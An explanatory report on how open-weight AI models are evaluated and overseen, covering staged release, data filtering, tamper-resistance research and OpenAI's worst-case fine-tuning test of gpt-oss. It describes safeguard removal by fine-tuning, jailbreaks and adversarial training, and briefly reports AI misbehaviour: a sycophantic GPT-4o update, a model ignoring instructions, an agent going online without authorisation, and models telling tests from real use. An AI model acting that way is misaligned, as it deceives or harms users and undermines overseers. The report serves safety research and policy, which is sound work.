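# The Role of Open-Weight Model Developers in AI Evaluation and Oversight

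## What are open-weight models, and who checks frontier AI?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and alter it. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and offer access only through their own service or a partner's. The difference matters for safety testing because most existing arrangements were designed for developers who still control the model and can give testers access, add filters later or shut it down. Models of both kinds are now close to the frontier, the highest general capability of their time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026.

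### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine which token comes next. Training starts with meaningless numbers and adjusts them gradually, using an enormous amount of text, until the model predicts that text well. The result is a file of weights, which can run to several hundred gigabytes for a model the size of Meta's Llama 4. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* explains that the weights hold everything from statistical relationships between words to factual associations and habits of reasoning.

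Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests, a stage called post-training. Post-training alone can turn an existing model into a new product. The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The model is the company's earlier Kimi K3 with far more computing power used for post-training, according to the company statement in The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

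Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and anyone who holds the weights can do it. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts. AI Central estimates that fine-tuning takes hours on one high-end chip with efficient methods such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. That cannot be true of the largest models, whose weights are too large to fit on any single chip. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards, the measures that keep a model from giving harmful help. Customers of closed models can sometimes fine-tune them too, on the developer's terms. Amazon's Nova Forge service lets companies build their own variants of its closed Nova models, but the customer never receives the weights, as eWeek's *Here's Everything AWS Announced at re:Invent 2025* (2025) pointed out.

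### Closed, open-weight and fully open

Claude Fable 5.2, which the US company Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, is a closed model. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable and Claude Mythos 5.2 are "the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users, while organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical work must apply. These restrictions can work only while no customer has the weights, since anyone who did could remove Fable's safeguards or use Mythos without applying.

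Kimi K3.1 Pro is the open-weight counterpart. It has about 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses about 104 billion for any one token. All of them can be downloaded from Hugging Face, the main public platform for storing and downloading models. Downloaders get the trained model but not instructions for making it. NVIDIA, a chip company that offers the earlier Kimi K3 to its customers, lists that model's training datasets and the methods used to collect and label them as undisclosed.

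A fully open model is released with its training data and code as well as its weights. One example is Olmo 3, a reasoning model that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025. Lambert (2026), who helped build the Olmo family, treats openness as a spectrum in his Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*. He puts Nvidia's Nemotron models in the middle because Nvidia publishes much but not all of their data. Full openness is rare among well-known models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of its data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. News reports often call all of these models "open source", which hides a difference that matters to testers. Someone who has only the weights can probe what a model does but cannot look up what it was trained on.

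Weights usually come with a licence, which is a contract that nothing in the file enforces. Lambert separates permissive licences, which allow nearly any use (DeepSeek's models, Xiaomi's MiMo, OpenAI's gpt-oss), from custom ones that add conditions. The licence for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 requires a security review for companies above a $10 billion threshold, and Meta's Muse comes with an acceptable use policy. Courts have tested few of these terms.

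### Who publishes weights, and why

Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models begins with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023, and all of its 2026 entries are Chinese. Besides Moonshot and Z.ai, the main Chinese publishers are DeepSeek, the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba with its Qwen family, and the electronics maker Xiaomi. Western companies have since released large open-weight models too. In October, Meta released an open-weight version of Muse Spark, which has 816 billion parameters according to NDTV's *Meta Releases Open-Weight Muse Spark Model For Coding, Agentic Tasks*. The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in the same week as Moonshot's release, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters.

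Estimates of how much people use these models vary by source. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, had open weights, and that seven of the eight came from China. But OpenRouter counts only its own traffic. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* (2026) presents OpenRouter's figures alongside an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, which found that US models received more than 90% of visits to American and Chinese AI websites in August 2025.

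Lambert says the commercial motive for giving away such expensive models is to "commoditize their complements", an old software-business phrase for making cheap whatever customers need alongside your own product. Amazon rents out computing power, and Ergo runs on its Bedrock cloud platform, on chips Amazon designed. Nvidia sells the best-known AI chips and publishes Nemotron. Huawei, which makes a Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips, had its Ascend chips ready to run K3.1 Pro on the day the weights came out, according to IT之家's *华为宣布昇腾 0 Day 支持 Kimi K3.1 Pro 推理部署，2.8 万亿级 MoE 模型能力再进阶* (2026). Wei Sun, an analyst cited by UA.News, thinks open models may steer work towards a company's cloud and hardware but calls lasting revenue uncertain.

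Moonshot has no chips to sell, so it sells access to its model and uses the licence to protect that business. Any company that offers Kimi K3 as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. The newsletter Interconnected called this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Alibaba gains reach from Qwen, which had become the most downloaded model family in the world by late 2025, according to data cited in Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025).

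National rivalry is also a factor in open-weight releases. Ron Diamant, a vice president in Amazon's chips division, told CNA's *Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference* that no American company of Amazon's reputation was offering an open-weight model, "so we decided to plug that hole". Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) reports that his colleague Peter DeSantis said customers wanted US-made weights because they were unsure about the security of foreign models and continued access to them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has asked Washington to lower the barriers for American open models, and also argues that a few companies should not control advanced AI. Lambert shares the worry about concentrated power, but his first reason for supporting open models is that scientists and students cannot study a model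 they can reach only through a company's service.

Several of these developers also sell closed models. BusinessLIVE's *OpenAI releases first open-weight AI language models* (2025) noted that the two gpt-oss models of August 2025 were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since 2019. OpenAI keeps its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, closed, as Amazon does with Nova and Alibaba did with its largest Qwen3 model. "Open-weight developer" therefore describes what a company did with a particular model, and a rule aimed at such developers would apply to firms with a closed flagship and a testing department as well as to firms that publish nearly everything they make.

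### One model from training to use

Kimi K3.1 Pro passed through four points at which someone could check it.

The earliest is training. Moonshot says it removed cybersecurity data from the training material to limit malicious use. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the released model solves 81% of the problems on one of Moonshot's internal tests, against 90.5% for a version without the restriction. This check is fairly informative because it compares the model with what it would otherwise have been, but only Moonshot could run it. Outsiders have neither the test nor the unrestricted version, so they have to take both numbers on trust.

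Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro to users of its own service on 23 October and put the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November. For those twelve days the model was effectively closed. Outsiders could question it, and Moonshot could have withdrawn it if they had found something alarming, which was no longer possible once the weights were public. *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, from news.at, warned readers that at the time of the launch, nobody outside the company had yet verified the test results it published.

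The third point is the host, which is either a platform that stores weights for download, such as Hugging Face, or a cloud company that runs the model for customers. A host can decline a model, remove it, or put filters around the copy it runs. This matters more for larger models. The weights of K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed. According to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, that all but rules out running it on a single machine with consumer graphics cards, so anyone without powerful hardware has to use a host. By contrast, Muse Spark can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, and the smaller gpt-oss model can run on an ordinary personal computer, so neither needs a host after the download.

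The last stage is use, where people do check open models, though often for quality. The Agent Arena leaderboard drew on more than 17,500 real working sessions with K3.1 Pro and ranked it first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall. Whoever runs a copy of a model is responsible for its safety in use. IBM offers gpt-oss to its customers. In *OpenAI’s open-source models available on IBM watsonx.ai*, IBM product managers Ruiz and Patel tell customers that the models have no content filters and that users should supply their own safeguards.

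The developer of a closed model can still stop it at this last point, as Anthropic did in 2026. Someone had alerted the US Commerce Department to a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model around its safeguards, that worked on Claude Fable 5. The government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic, many of whose staff are foreign nationals, suspended both models worldwide, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 model family and Work tool* recounts. Moonshot could shut down its own service in the same way, but it could not disable the copies that other people have downloaded.

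### The kinds of checker

What a checker can find depends on its access to the model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish black-box access (asking questions and reading answers), grey-box access (a partial view of the model's internal workings) and white-box access (the weights, training data and development records). Publishing a model's weights gives everyone a good part of white-box access, but not the training data or development records. Their study, for the British defence think tank RUSI, covers only closed models, as is typical of the field.

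| Checker | What it sees | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| The developer itself | Training data, unfinished versions, internal tests, and use of its own service | Training, a release or its own service, but not copies already downloaded |
| Third-party evaluator: an outside organisation that tests models or safeguards, such as METR or Apollo Research | Whatever access the developer grants, or the weights once they are public | Nothing directly; its findings may persuade the developer to wait |
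| Embedded evaluator: a third-party evaluator working inside the developer | Models, staff and records, on a continuing basis | Nothing, unless its agreement with the developer gives it a say; it can object early |
| Auditor: an outside body that checks claims and practices against a standard | The records and procedures that the standard covers | Its own approval, which counts for as much as law or contract makes it count |
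| Government institute, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Models that developers submit, and any public weights | Little by itself; the government behind it may hold up a launch |

In the right-hand column, the developer holds most of the power. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade* reported that in September 2026 OpenAI abandoned its planned GPT-6.1 Astra because the model frequently ignored instructions, and partly suspended the training of its most advanced systems after one of its agents went online without authorisation. Governments have used such power less often. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government* reported that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners under US pressure, and that the Commerce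 Department approved the public launch only after CAISI had run more tests. It added that no binding standard for such decisions existed.

Both cases concern closed models. By contrast, the US government would leave open-weight models out of its voluntary safety tests, two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters in August, according to The Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. This leaves open whether the developers of those models should still take part in evaluation, and in what form. It is also unclear who should test the models, since most testers have learned their work on closed models and with the developer's permission. Open-weight models could also undermine pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work and rules can keep up. It is hard to see how a pause, or a rule that one country enforces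 on its own companies, would hold if anyone could download a comparable model a few months later.

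## What does publishing the weights change?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses most of its control over the model. It can't reverse this, whereas the developer of a closed model can still publish the weights later. Outsiders gain things that closed services rarely offer, such as access to the model's internals and a copy that stays the same between tests. How much the loss of control matters depends partly on whether developers can build safeguards into the weights. They have made progress, but in small models those safeguards have been easy to undo.

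### What happens to each control

The developer of a closed model can monitor requests to its service, so it may notice a customer who keeps asking for pieces of a cyberattack. Once the weights are public, people can also run the model elsewhere, where the developer can't see their requests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) suggests some substitutes: studying abuse on comparable closed services, checking the altered versions that people upload to public platforms, and sharing warnings between developers. Developers can learn from these what kinds of misuse are happening, but not who is running a private copy or why. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, wrote the framework with Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, so an open-weight developer is acknowledging these limits.

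Publishing a model's weights weakens account bans, because people no longer need an account to use the model. Moonshot can ban someone from its own service, but that person can still download Kimi K3.1 Pro. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer can act on a breach only after finding out about it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence. Companies that host the model can still refuse customers, which matters most for models too large to run at home.

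Input and output filters are programs, separate from the model, that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Developers can publish filters too, as Alibaba did with Qwen3Guard and IBM with Granite Guardian. A company that wants its staff to use a model safely can install one, but someone who wants to misuse the model will leave it out. They will also leave out hidden marks like those some closed services add to show that an image or text came from AI.

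A developer can control who has access to a model only until it publishes the weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages because the model's abilities could help attackers as well as defenders. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai opened its service to more users, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) discusses intermediate options, such as keeping a few layers of the model on the developer's servers or encrypting the weights. Neither is ready, because attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of a model, and current encryption methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters.

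Open and closed models differ most in how their developers can patch or withdraw them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, its larger open-weight model, which Casper and colleagues say had more than three million downloads a month. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected model, but everyone who has the old one decides whether to switch. Many products built on the same base model may therefore keep the same flaw. Taking the weights off Hugging Face makes a model harder to find but doesn't affect existing copies.

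Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards deliberately removed have appeared since its release. Some of the harm from altered models is well documented. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

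Tse and colleagues point out that mainly well-resourced groups can retrain the largest models, because doing so takes so much hardware and expertise. This protection may not last, since one such group can strip the safeguards and publish the result for people with no skill. They conclude that developers should set a lower danger threshold for a model they plan to publish than for one they plan to keep private. Some abilities may be tolerable only with filters and account checks, which no longer apply once the weights are published.

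### Why further training weakens refusals

Without the outer controls, only what the model learned in training remains. Most models learn to refuse dangerous requests during post-training, when they may already know a good deal about dangerous subjects. Refusal training changes how a model responds to certain requests but leaves most of that knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, explains that researchers call the result a "wrapper" around the model's abilities.

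Further training adjusts the same weights again. It can weaken a model's refusals without teaching it anything new about a dangerous subject, because earlier training added those refusals late and fairly lightly. A company may even weaken them by accident when it fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss the change.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. Some train the model against simulated attacks, and others use "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge of a subject from a finished model. Developers of these defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning (a step is one small adjustment of the weights). Casper and colleagues report that when other teams attack the same defences, the best last several hundred steps. In *TamperBench*, Hossain,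 Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including some with added defences, and found at least one effective way past each model's safeguards.

### Keeping the knowledge out

The alternative is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. The best-known test of this is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by a team largely from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The team trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered text, and the others on the same kind of text with documents related to biological threats removed.

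The filter had two stages. A simple program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, and about 91% passed without further review. A small language model then classified the rest to determine which to remove. This second stage used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model. The team also trained a version of the model on data from a stricter filter, which skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list caught, between 8% and 9% of the total.

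The team tested the models on a public set of biology questions that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The questions needed cleaning up first, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder format in which they could not compare the possible answers, and they had no apparent loss of general ability.

The team fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times longer than models with the best post-training defences. In a test that matters for ordinary users, the team also fine-tuned the models on harmless encyclopedia text. The filtered models still lacked biothreat knowledge afterwards, while the post-training defence quickly stopped working.

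Filtering failed when the team gave the model a passage containing the answer. A model that wasn't trained on a subject can still use information about it in a prompt, and many models now come with search tools. Adding a post-training defence helped, but combining the passage with fine-tuning beat every defence the team tried. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it too, so the model may add little. That is reasonable for a single fact, but less so for a long project where much of the work is knowing what to look for. Casper and colleagues say nobody has properly tested whether a model is worse at searching for information on a subject left out of its training data.

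### Newer results, for and against

The strongest support since then comes from two studies that used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on data from which they had removed individual words and phrases rather than whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Filtering worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging because frontier models are far larger.

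Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained the model to be bad at medicine. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then interrupted training every 50 steps to push the model away from some of those documents. They measured how much medical text each model needed in fine-tuning to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At one billion parameters, a model trained this way needed about twenty times as much as a model with filtering alone. At 113 million parameters, their smallest size, it needed only three times as much.

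These ratios are large, but the amounts behind them are small. The twentyfold increase was from 0.10 million tokens to 2.09 million, which is roughly a ten-thousandth of the text the model had seen in training. Word-by-word filtering without suppression, which Glarou and Jaggi also tried, needed only 0.23 million tokens. The factor of 7,000 therefore describes a model's lack of knowledge when training ends, and is a poor guide to how long that lasts.

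Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) present the clearest evidence on the other side in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Protein language models learn from protein sequences instead of sentences, and biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and some already leave viral data out of training as a safeguard. The team, which includes researchers at UK AISI, trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data.

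The filtering worked at first. As the models grew, the filtered ones made only 36% of the usual gains in predicting viral mutations, but 99% of the usual gains for other proteins. However, most of the loss was in one family of viruses, and some families were almost unaffected. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 in rented computing time in the most expensive case.

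Maiwald and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to "Deep Ignorance" and estimated that reversing its safeguard would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resisting until the end of the 10,000 steps, while Maiwald and colleagues treat that as about the point where the lost performance returns. The cost is small on either reading, but the estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable training text and knows how to use it. For some subjects, the text may be harder to get than the computing power.

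Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues find that it works for whole fields of science or engineering but not for narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies such as toxicity. Cybersecurity is hard to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Consistent with this, Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro still solved most of the problems on the company's internal test after the company removed its cybersecurity data. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image models trained only on images that had passed a safety filter still produced some unsafe pictures, and that later fine-tuning on only safe images made them produce more.

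Someone also has to label the dangerous material before a filter can remove it, and a large training set contains hundreds of millions of documents in many languages. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a different approach, in which training concentrates knowledge of a subject in a small part of the model that the developer can later remove. Earlier experiments with this approach succeeded even when only half the harmful examples were labeled. A developer could then publish the version without the dangerous part and offer the full version to trusted users through its own service.

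Filtering is the most durable of the established defences, but the evidence for it comes from small models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 400 times the size of the largest model in these filtering experiments. In the protein study, filters were harder to undo in larger models, so undoing one may be much harder at the frontier, but nobody has shown that it becomes hard enough to stop a determined group. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still lists the real-world effectiveness of such defences as a gap in the evidence.

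### The sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues describe 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. The 22 authors include researchers from universities, Hugging Face and UK AISI. They sort the problems into five groups by stage, from training data to what happens after a model's release.

| Group | Open problems | Use for oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to filter at scale and across languages; how dangerous abilities arise from harmless text | Indirect: tells an overseer how far to trust a developer's filter |
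| Tamper-resistant training and unlearning | Making unlearning last; planting false beliefs without side effects; stopping a model from using harmful information it looks up | Indirect: gives overseers a safeguard worth requiring |
| Tampering evaluations | Building reliable tests; choosing which alterations to test; finding the most informative attacks and defences; testing thousands of models | Direct: shows what a published model could become |
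| Staged deployment | Protecting the withheld part of a split model; making split models fast enough; using special hardware or encryption | Direct: gives testers time while the developer can still change course |
| Provenance and forensics | Marking models durably; tracing a model's ancestry; proving how a developer trained a model | Direct: helps establish where a model came from and what its developer did |

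The last group gets less attention than filtering but may matter more to a regulator. Investigators who find a harmful model on someone's computer would want to know which published model it came from and who changed it. Common alterations, including fine-tuning and compression, can remove existing marks. Methods for inferring ancestry compare models in pairs, so mapping every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons.

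Proof of training would let outsiders check claims like Moonshot's about the data it removed. In principle, a developer could prove mathematically that it had left certain data out, without showing anyone the data. For models the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, this requires far too much computation to be practical today.

Casper and colleagues also read the technical documents for popular language models released by ten organisations in 2025 to see what developers disclose. Six of the ten mentioned choosing training data for safety, often in only a few sentences. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways of tracing the model, and only OpenAI reported a worst-case fine-tuning test, for gpt-oss. At least one developer has since changed its practice, as GLM-5.3's staged release shows. Developers may also have used safeguards they did not report, but outside checkers cannot assess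 those.

### What outsiders gain

Much of this section's evidence against safeguards exists because researchers had the weights. Hossain and colleagues did not need the developers' permission, and they could attack the models in ways that a company might not allow on its own service. Rival teams found the gap between thousands of steps and several hundred because they could test defences that others had built. With a closed model, the public would often have only the developer's figure.

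Publishing the weights also lets researchers examine the many layers of calculation a model uses to produce an answer. They can record what happens in each layer, change it and see how the answer changes. Much work on interpretability, the attempt to explain how a model reaches its outputs, depends on this access, which a service that returns only text cannot provide. Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A tester who sees only the answers might mistake good behaviour in a test for good behaviour generally, and examining the internals offers another way to check. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

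A downloaded model also doesn't change, so another team can repeat a test on the same weights years later and check whether the first result was wrong. Closed services can change between tests, sometimes for good reasons. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, it protected users but also withdrew the version researchers would have needed to study what had gone wrong. Repeating the training is harder than repeating a test because it also requires the data and code, which few developers publish. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models, along with data and code, so others can study how removing a subject from the training data affects a model.

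Defenders do not have to wait for the developer either. The models that Hossain and colleagues tested included five versions of Meta's Llama 3 to which research teams had added their own protections. All five failed, but the teams could try their ideas on a widely used model, and other researchers could show where the protections failed. In cybersecurity, a hospital or power company can run an open-weight model on its own machines to look for weaknesses or respond to an attack, without sending sensitive records to an AI company. It can also keep using the model if the AI company raises its prices or closes its service.

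Access to the weights does not guarantee good research. The biggest models need expensive hardware, which many universities lack. Some open-weight developers also hinder good-faith safety testing with legal language or technical obstacles, according to Casper and colleagues. Researchers with the weights may therefore still worry about publishing their findings.

Closed models are not always safe either. Rathi and Radford note that jailbreaks that are easy to find also get past the filters around closed models. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through their service, and researchers have used such services to weaken safeguards without access to the weights. But the developer of a closed model has a chance to respond, as Anthropic did when it suspended Claude Fable 5.

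The advantage of closed weights lasts only while they stay private. A thief who copied the files could alter the model as freely as someone who downloads an open one. The developer could not recall the stolen copy, and outside researchers and defenders would still have no copy.

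## How should open weights be tested before release?

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to find serious problems beforehand, because it cannot withdraw the model afterwards. Other people will remove the model's safeguards, train it on new material and connect it to better tools, so the developer needs to test the model as it will ship and also estimate what it could do after those changes. OpenAI attempted such an estimate for gpt-oss in 2025 by training the model to be as dangerous as possible and measuring the result. The test produced useful evidence, but outsiders could check only parts of it, and few other developers have published similar tests.

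### Which version of the model to test

Safety reports for open-weight models have often measured how reliably the model refuses harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) cite Meta's report on Llama 3 and Google's on Gemma as examples, and object that a determined attacker would not use the model as released. They tested gpt-oss before and after removing its refusals. The released model scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After further training, it beat the experts' score of about 20%.

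Open-weight models that no longer refuse harmful requests are easy to find. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had fine-tuned to remove their safeguards. A developer can therefore expect someone to do the same to its own model, probably soon after release.

People can alter a model by fine-tuning it, but also by merging its weights with those of other models, compressing it, deleting parts of the network or interfering with its internal calculations. Casper and colleagues point out that most research on tampering has looked at fine-tuning, so a model that withstands it might still be vulnerable to another method. Fine-tuning tests can also be misleading because their results depend on the training data and on technical settings such as the size of each adjustment. If an attack fails, the testers may have chosen poor settings.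 Trying every combination is impractical, and nobody yet knows which few attacks would represent the rest.

Tests should also account for the tools a model can use, since a model that can search the web and run programs can do more than one that answers from memory. The weights stay the same after release, but the tools and the methods for getting good work out of a model improve. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning took a model well beyond its advertised abilities. A developer cannot test a model with the tools of three years from now, but it can check whether the model's scores are still rising as testers put in more effort. If the scores are still rising, the developer should allow a wider safety margin.

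Finally, testers have to decide how much money and skill to assume the attacker has. Casper and colleagues note that some fine-tuning attacks may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, while a government or a company could spend millions. A worst-case fine-tuning test assumes an attacker near the top of that range. If the model stays below the danger level, cheaper attacks of the same kind will probably fail too. If it doesn't, the developer also needs to know how little an attacker could spend to reach that level, because far fewer people can spend $5 million than $50.

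### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI ran its worst-case test on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions: whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity under OpenAI's own safety framework, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. A model counts as High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help to create known biological threats.

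Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled team of attackers with good training infrastructure, specialised data and a seven-figure computing budget, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The budget is generous, since training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At a few dollars an hour, the attackers could spend roughly as much on altering the model as OpenAI spent on that training run. The researchers left out the framework's third category, AI that improves itself, because the model was far from High in that category and extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

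The team used reinforcement learning, which meant rewarding the model for successful attempts at tasks. To remove the refusals, they rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, with little loss of general ability. For biology, they then trained the model to use a web browser while working on specialist problems. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 practice hacking challenges, giving it standard security tools and blocking websites that contained the solutions. They published only an outline of the method and kept the altered weights private.

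The table gives the main results. OpenAI's closed model o3 serves as a comparison because OpenAI had already judged it to be below High.

| Test | Human comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating biological threats | Experts: about 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on biology | 63% for a strong individual expert; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
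| Troubleshooting virology experiments | Average: 40% | Above average, below o3 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | Median expert: 42% | Below the median expert |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | Strong expert: 36.4% | Below the strong expert |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Not measured | Three percentage points below o3 |
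| Five attacks on simulated computer networks | Not measured | Solved none unaided |

The extra training greatly improved the model's results in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It still did worse than o3 on nearly every test. Wallace and colleagues found that it scored one point higher than o3 on the multiple-choice questions, but in the model card, which used the final release version, o3 scored higher there too.

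In cybersecurity, the training barely improved the model's performance. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals did not help, and web access hardly helped either. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own machines might manage that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would be hard to hide.

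Filtering the training data for gpt-oss may have done little to limit what the model knew about biology. OpenAI filtered out hazardous biology and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. It did not make those cuts for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, yet the two models did about equally well on biology tests. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers might therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. But they also say that restoring the filtered documents could make the model more dangerous, which they did not test. The more thorough filtering in "Deep Ignorance" had a much clearer effect on what the models knew.

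OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High capability in either field. OpenAI released both models on 5 August 2025. The cybersecurity evidence for that decision was fairly strong, because an expensive attack had barely improved a model that could not complete any of the simulated network attacks unaided.

The biology evidence left a smaller margin for error. OpenAI was already treating another of its closed models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. According to METR (2025), which reviewed the method, o3 was also close to the threshold. It had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, falling short only on ProtocolQA. The assessment therefore depended heavily on whether finding errors in laboratory protocols is a good measure of danger. An outside reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds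 because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it measured something the other tests missed. The poor results on TroubleshootingBench support OpenAI's conclusion, because that test's protocols came from scientists' own laboratory work and the model could not have found them online.

OpenAI also used the same High threshold that it applies to closed models. Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend a lower threshold for models that a developer plans to publish. On that view, the finding that gpt-oss was slightly less capable than o3 is less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI could monitor o3's users. The test did not make gpt-oss harder to alter either, and the Future of Life Institute (2025), which compares developers' safety practices, lists the model as having no tamper-resistant safeguards.

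### What the outside reviewers checked

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the fine-tuning method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper and details of the training data, and could question the researchers for an hour. The results they saw came from o4-mini, the model on which OpenAI first tried the method.

METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI had asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, which ruled out any major redesign. It counted nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, and 11 of the 22 it received from all reviewers. Some changed the test itself. For example, METR wanted the biology training to resemble ProtocolQA more closely, so OpenAI added laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes for the model to find, which made the simulated attack stronger on the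 most important test.

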